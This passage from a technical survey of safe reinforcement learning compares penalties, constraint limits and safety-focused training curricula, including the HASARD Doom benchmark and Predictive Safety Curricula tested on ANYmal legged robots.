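The program raises λ when the cost is above the limit and lowers λ when the cost is below it. In the busy corridor, λ would settle at 35. Adding the existing 5 points gives 40, the value at which the two speeds tie.

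The limit usually applies to the average over all levels, so what it permits depends on which levels the teacher offers. If a tenth of the corridors are busy and the rest are quiet, a robot that always drives fast causes 0.1 × 0.26 + 0.9 × 0.026 ≈ 0.049 collisions per trip. It stays within the limit but hits somebody on 26% of its trips through busy corridors. If the teacher makes half of the corridors busy, the average rises to 0.143, and the robot has to slow down to meet the limit.

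*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) compared the two remedies in six tasks built on the video game Doom, each with its own reward and safety cost. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and avoids poisonous ones. On the hardest level, agents trained with the costs subtracted from the reward did almost nothing, with an average reward of 0.01 and a cost of 0.02. Agents trained with a constrained method called P3O had a reward of 14.29 and a cost of 4.19.

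In another task, the agent has to blow up barrels without hurting bystanders. The penalty was too weak here. On the hardest level, agents trained with it incurred a cost of 19.79, compared with 23.72 for agents that ignored costs and 4.87 for the constrained method PPOPID. But a penalty can work well. On the middle level of a weapon-carrying task, agents trained with one earned more reward than those trained with any constrained method, at a much lower cost.

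### Curricula for learning under a limit

A limit can also make an agent overcautious. Patel and Truong (2026) argue in *Co2PO* that in multi-agent systems, methods that adjust a Lagrange multiplier often suppress exploration and make the agents too conservative. Tomilin and colleagues mapped where an agent moved as it learned the easiest level of Remedy Rush with PPOPID. The agent first wandered at random, then collected items greedily and incurred a high cost. It then restricted its movements to get below the limit, and only later learned to collect many items safely.

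Agents did better on the hardest level when they trained on easier levels first. Those that trained only on the hardest level for 300 million steps earned 6.65 with a cost of 3.89, while those that spent 100 million steps on each of the three levels earned 18.82 with a cost of 4.90. Tomilin and colleagues report that the gradual start prevents overly cautious behavior. The figures are consistent with this, because the directly trained agents took in less poison but earned only about a third as much. Longer training on the hardest level didn't make up the difference, as PPOPID agents trained there for 500 million steps earned 13.51.

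In a task about hitting distant targets without harming bystanders, the same schedule raised the reward from 11.46 to 15.32 while the cost hardly changed. The gain seems to come more from better aim than from less caution. Both experiments used a fixed sequence of three hand-made levels, so they don't test an automatic teacher.

Another way to avoid early overcaution is to loosen the limit at first. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2023), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents trained with their curriculum, CLiC, earned more reward in deployment than those trained only under the strict limits. Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, also tighten the constraints gradually during training. Toonen and Simão (2025), in *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, instead have agents learn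 in safer environments before they enter more dangerous ones.

Turchetta and colleagues designed an early curriculum of this kind to prevent accidents during training. Their teacher chooses rescues rather than levels. When the student enters a dangerous state, the teacher returns it to a safe one, and over many students the teacher learns which type of rescue to use at each stage. In a simulated Moon landing, students with the learned sequence of rescues failed 1.6 times on average during training, compared with 1,228.8 times for students without a teacher. But they were no safer afterwards, failing 10.5% of their test landings, compared with 7.9% for students trained without rescues. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) describes a similar teacher that steps in when an action has a high cost, and does so less often as the student improves.

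*Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) gives the teacher control over the tasks. Its method, Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG), starts with tasks where the agent's cost is low. Once the agent is safe on those, SCG favors tasks with a high reward, and finally moves towards the tasks the agent has to perform once deployed.

SCG addresses a problem demonstrated in a maze with a hazardous area between the start and the final goals. A curriculum that ignores the hazard gradually moves the practice goals towards the final ones, which puts many practice goals inside the hazard. The agent then either drives through the hazard or stays out and fails.

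They measure safety during training by *constraint violation regret*, which adds up how far each episode's expected cost Cₗ exceeds the limit:

Σₗ max(Cₗ − d, 0)

This differs from a policy's regret on a level because it compares the cost with a fixed limit, not with the best achievable result. Setting negative differences to zero prevents safe episodes from offsetting unsafe ones. If the limit is 5 and the costs alternate between 10 and 0, the differences of +5 and −5 would otherwise cancel out. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) warns that an algorithm can then have zero regret while every second episode is unsafe.

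In the maze and two simulated navigation tasks, SCG's agents reached zero cost and the highest success rate in the median run. Prioritized level replay did worse, even though it used the same constrained learning algorithm. A curriculum that considered only cost also did not consistently produce the best policies. When SCG skipped its low-cost phase in the box-pushing task, several runs ended with unsafe policies, so the order of training tasks also affected the final agent.

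### How Predictive Safety Curricula work

A robot that trains entirely in simulation can fall without hurting anybody, so the teacher can seek out dangerous situations once the robot has basic skills. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) at ANYbotics do this for ANYmal, the company's family of four-legged robots.

Their method, PSC, works as follows:

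1. The policy trains with an ordinary terrain curriculum until that curriculum reaches its hardest level.
2. The simulator records a safety cost at every step.
3. A separate network, the *safety critic*, learns to predict the distribution of the discounted cost still to come.
4. The program takes the upper tail of the predicted distribution at every step and averages it over the episode, which gives the episode's score.
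5. Terrains and walking commands with high scores come up more often. So do the random events that occurred in high-scoring episodes, such as a particular friction or a push.
6. The policy continues to learn from its usual reward.

The safety cost has three equally weighted parts. The first starts when the torso tilts by more than 60°, and the second when part of a leg folds to within 35 cm of the center of the body. The third adds 1 for each thigh or shank (lower leg) that touches something with a force of more than 1 newton, however hard the contact.

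The critic predicts 32 evenly spaced quantiles of the future cost, and the score uses the average of the highest two. Suppose the robot scrapes a shank on every run up one staircase, for a total cost of 2 per run. On another staircase, 15 of 16 runs have zero cost and the other includes a bad fall, with a cost of 20. A teacher that used average cost would favor the first staircase, where the average is 2, over the second, where it is 1.25. PSC favors the second because its highest two quantiles average 20, compared with 2 for the first.

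PSC still chooses terrains with low safety scores sometimes, because it makes 30% of its choices at random. If three terrains have safety scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 after rescaling, PSC chooses them about 57%, 33% and 10% of the time. These figures leave out two smaller terms that favor terrain levels the robot hasn't visited recently or often. PSC reuses a stored random event 40% of the time and otherwise draws a new one.

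PSC changes the scenarios the robot practices in but not its reward. In the busy corridor where collisions carry only a small penalty, a robot trained with PSC would still drive fast, however often it practiced there, because driving fast earns the most reward. The walking reward in these experiments already includes penalties for falls and collisions. PSC gives the robot more practice at avoiding harm that the reward already discourages, so it doesn't replace a larger penalty or a limit.

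### Results in simulation

Ovinnikov and colleagues compared four curricula on a simulated ANYmal-D, with six training runs each of about 590 million steps. They tested the policies on three mixes of terrain. One weights every difficulty level equally, and the other two put increasing weight on harder levels. The table shows how often the robot's torso hit something on the two harder mixes.

| Curriculum | Middle mix | Hardest mix |
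|---|---|---|
| Terrain curriculum alone | 8.80% | 10.93% |
| Prioritized level replay | 7.71% | 9.24% |
| Learning progress | 6.19% | 7.19% |
| PSC | 4.81% | 6.69% |

PSC also had the lowest failure rate on the even mix and on all three mixes with noisier sensors, but its lead over learning progress on the even mix was only 0.16 percentage points. The largest lead, 1.38 points on the middle mix, is less than twice its standard error, assuming independent runs. The replay results varied even more, with a standard deviation of 4.65 points between runs on that mix.

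The replay method in this comparison uses the original PLR score and is not robust PLR. The comparison also leaves out ACCEL, so it doesn't show that PSC is better than the strongest regret-based methods.

PSC's lead over learning progress, a good ordinary curriculum, depends on how PSC summarizes predicted harm. Averaged over all six test conditions, PSC's success rate was 93.05%, compared with about 92.3% for learning progress, calculated from the reported differences. The success rate fell to 90.40% when the score used the critic's average prediction, and to 91.38% when it used the worst recorded costs without a critic. Making the tail wider or narrower also lowered the success rate. None of these variants did better than learning progress, so choosing terrain by predicted harm is not enough by itself to beat it.

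The two leading curricula also had similar terrain, and late in training they assigned only about 4% of the practice differently. This figure doesn't include the events PSC replays, which may account for part of its lead.

Ovinnikov and colleagues ranked the robot's states by the critic's predicted risk and checked what happened in the next two seconds. In the tenth ranked riskiest, torso collisions were 6.9 times as common as average, and thigh or shank contacts were 2.8 times as common. A harm score is easier to check than a regret estimate because the simulator records the actual harm.

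These failure rates can't show whether a policy is overcautious, because a robot that stays upright for 40 seconds counts as successful even if it hardly moves. In a further experiment, policies for the ANYmal-X had to climb simulated stairs to a goal before time ran out, so they couldn't succeed by standing still. PSC's policies succeeded 88.5% of the time on average, compared with 87.0% for learning progress and 86.9% for prioritized level replay. At the hardest setting, the rates were 62.5%, 59.9% and 59.1%. With three runs per method, these differences are also uncertain.

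### Results on real robots

In the hardware tests, the robots ran policies trained in two stages, like Lee and colleagues' controller. In one test, an ANYmal-D walked over an open step 25 cm high and 40 cm deep. Ovinnikov and colleagues tested three training runs per curriculum, with 100 crossings each, and marked the contacts by hand from recordings.

With PSC, the robot hit a shank on 10.7 of every 100 crossings, 63% less often than with learning progress (29.0) and also less often than with the ordinary terrain curriculum (25.7). PSC had the lowest count in all three runs. But the robot scuffed its feet twice as often with PSC as with learning progress, 29.0 times per 100 crossings compared with 14.3. The safety cost doesn't include foot contacts, so PSC didn't select scenarios to give the robot extra practice at avoiding them.

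The other test compared one PSC policy with one policy from the ordinary curriculum, each over 50 trips up and down a staircase. With the ordinary policy, the robot hit a shank in 33 trials. With the PSC policy, it never did, and it scuffed its feet half as often. Average speeds were practically the same, so the robot didn't avoid collisions by slowing down. It appears to have learned to move its legs more skillfully, which is valuable but isn't caution in the sense of slowing or stopping for a hazard.

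This is much stronger hardware evidence than exists for any regret-based teacher, but it comes from the robot's manufacturer and covers only one step and one staircase. Neither hardware test included prioritized level replay.

### Harm that nobody can prevent

A scenario can have a high predicted harm even when the robot can't avoid that harm. The scenario in which the trolley hits the delivery robot whatever the robot does has zero regret but a very high harm score. The problem can get worse during training, because the scores of other collisions fall as the robot learns to avoid them, which leaves the trolley scenario at the top of the list. RACGEN, an earlier risk-aware curriculum, has a similar weakness. Ovinnikov and colleagues describe it as concentrating on conditions with low returns, and unavoidable accidents also lower returns.

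The terrain curriculum underneath PSC is its main protection, since it determines which combinations of terrain and command PSC can choose. PSC also starts choosing only after the robot has progressed to the hardest level, so much of the terrain should be passable by then. The random choices limit the waste further.

This protection covers random events less well. A shove may be too strong for any policy to withstand, or a stair too slippery to climb. If such an event causes a fall, PSC stores it with a high score and may use it again. The engineer has to prevent this by setting sensible ranges for pushes and friction, or by adding a feasibility limit like those used for simulated traffic.

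### Regret measured in safety cost

One could instead subtract the harm that no policy can avoid. The *safety regret* of a policy would be its expected safety cost on a level minus the lowest cost that any policy could achieve there:

C(π, θ) − min_π′ C(π′, θ)

The trolley would then score zero. But in most corridors, the policy with the lowest cost is to stay at the charging station, so a student could remove all its safety regret by staying there. A better comparison would include only policies that deliver the parcel where delivery is possible. The following table uses the busy corridor and the crowded lobby from above, and assumes that the robot can still deliver after the trolley hits it.

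| Level | Student's collision rate | Lowest possible | Lowest while delivering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling trolley | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Busy corridor | 26% | 0% | 1% |
| Crowded lobby | 22% | 0% | 20% |

Scoring scenarios by harm alone selects the trolley. Safety regret relative to policies that deliver is 0, 25 and 2 percentage points in the three scenarios, so it selects the busy corridor, where the student has the most to learn. It would do so even if the reward penalized collisions only lightly, but the student would still need a larger collision penalty or a limit on collisions to learn the right behavior there.

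The lowest achievable cost is as hard to find as the best achievable return. Using the lowest cost so far as the benchmark would count bad luck as avoidable harm, just as MaxMC counts it as regret. A safer benchmark would be the average cost over several trips by the slow, hand-written controller suggested earlier, although it would miss harm that only a more skillful robot could avoid.

No published method appears to choose levels by safety regret. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, comes closest. Its generator looks for the traffic scenario with the highest risk to the current policy, provided that some policy could reach a minimum safety threshold in it. A further step selects scenarios that suit the current policy's ability. The threshold removes scenarios that no policy could handle safely enough, as in the method of Lanier and colleagues, but it doesn't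 measure how much harm the current policy could avoid in the rest. A scenario where the best policy barely meets the threshold can therefore rank above one where the best policy is perfectly safe.

*DeliveryGym* (2026) applies a related idea to simulated city deliveries. After every 200 training runs, it tests how well the agent obeys traffic rules, recovers from obstacles and plans several orders, then devotes 70% of the practice to the weaker skills. A filter keeps only tasks that the agent can complete safely and at a profit, and the blocked streets in these tasks have a feasible detour. The agent therefore practices finding another way, but this targeted practice doesn't teach it when to give up.

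*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) generates a sequence of scenarios to improve a probabilistic guarantee of safety. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) proves separate bounds on lost reward and constraint violations for an agent that learns against an adversary. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) gradually makes dangerous traffic more aggressive and more frequent. It reports safety cost, reward and route completion separately, which makes it easier to notice when a car stays safe by not driving.

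*Learning of Robot Safety Policies via Adversarial Synthetic Scenarios* (Dorofeev, Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) proposes a game between two AI agents, in the hope of finding dangerous cases that random simulation or a hand-written list would miss. A Red Team constructs hazardous situations, and a Blue Team revises the robot's safety policies to prevent the failures. The paper formulates the problem and proposes an architecture but has no results yet. If the Red Team earned credit for every failure, it could keep choosing one that the Blue Team can't prevent, such as the rolling trolley, so the game would also need a way to check whether the harm was preventable.
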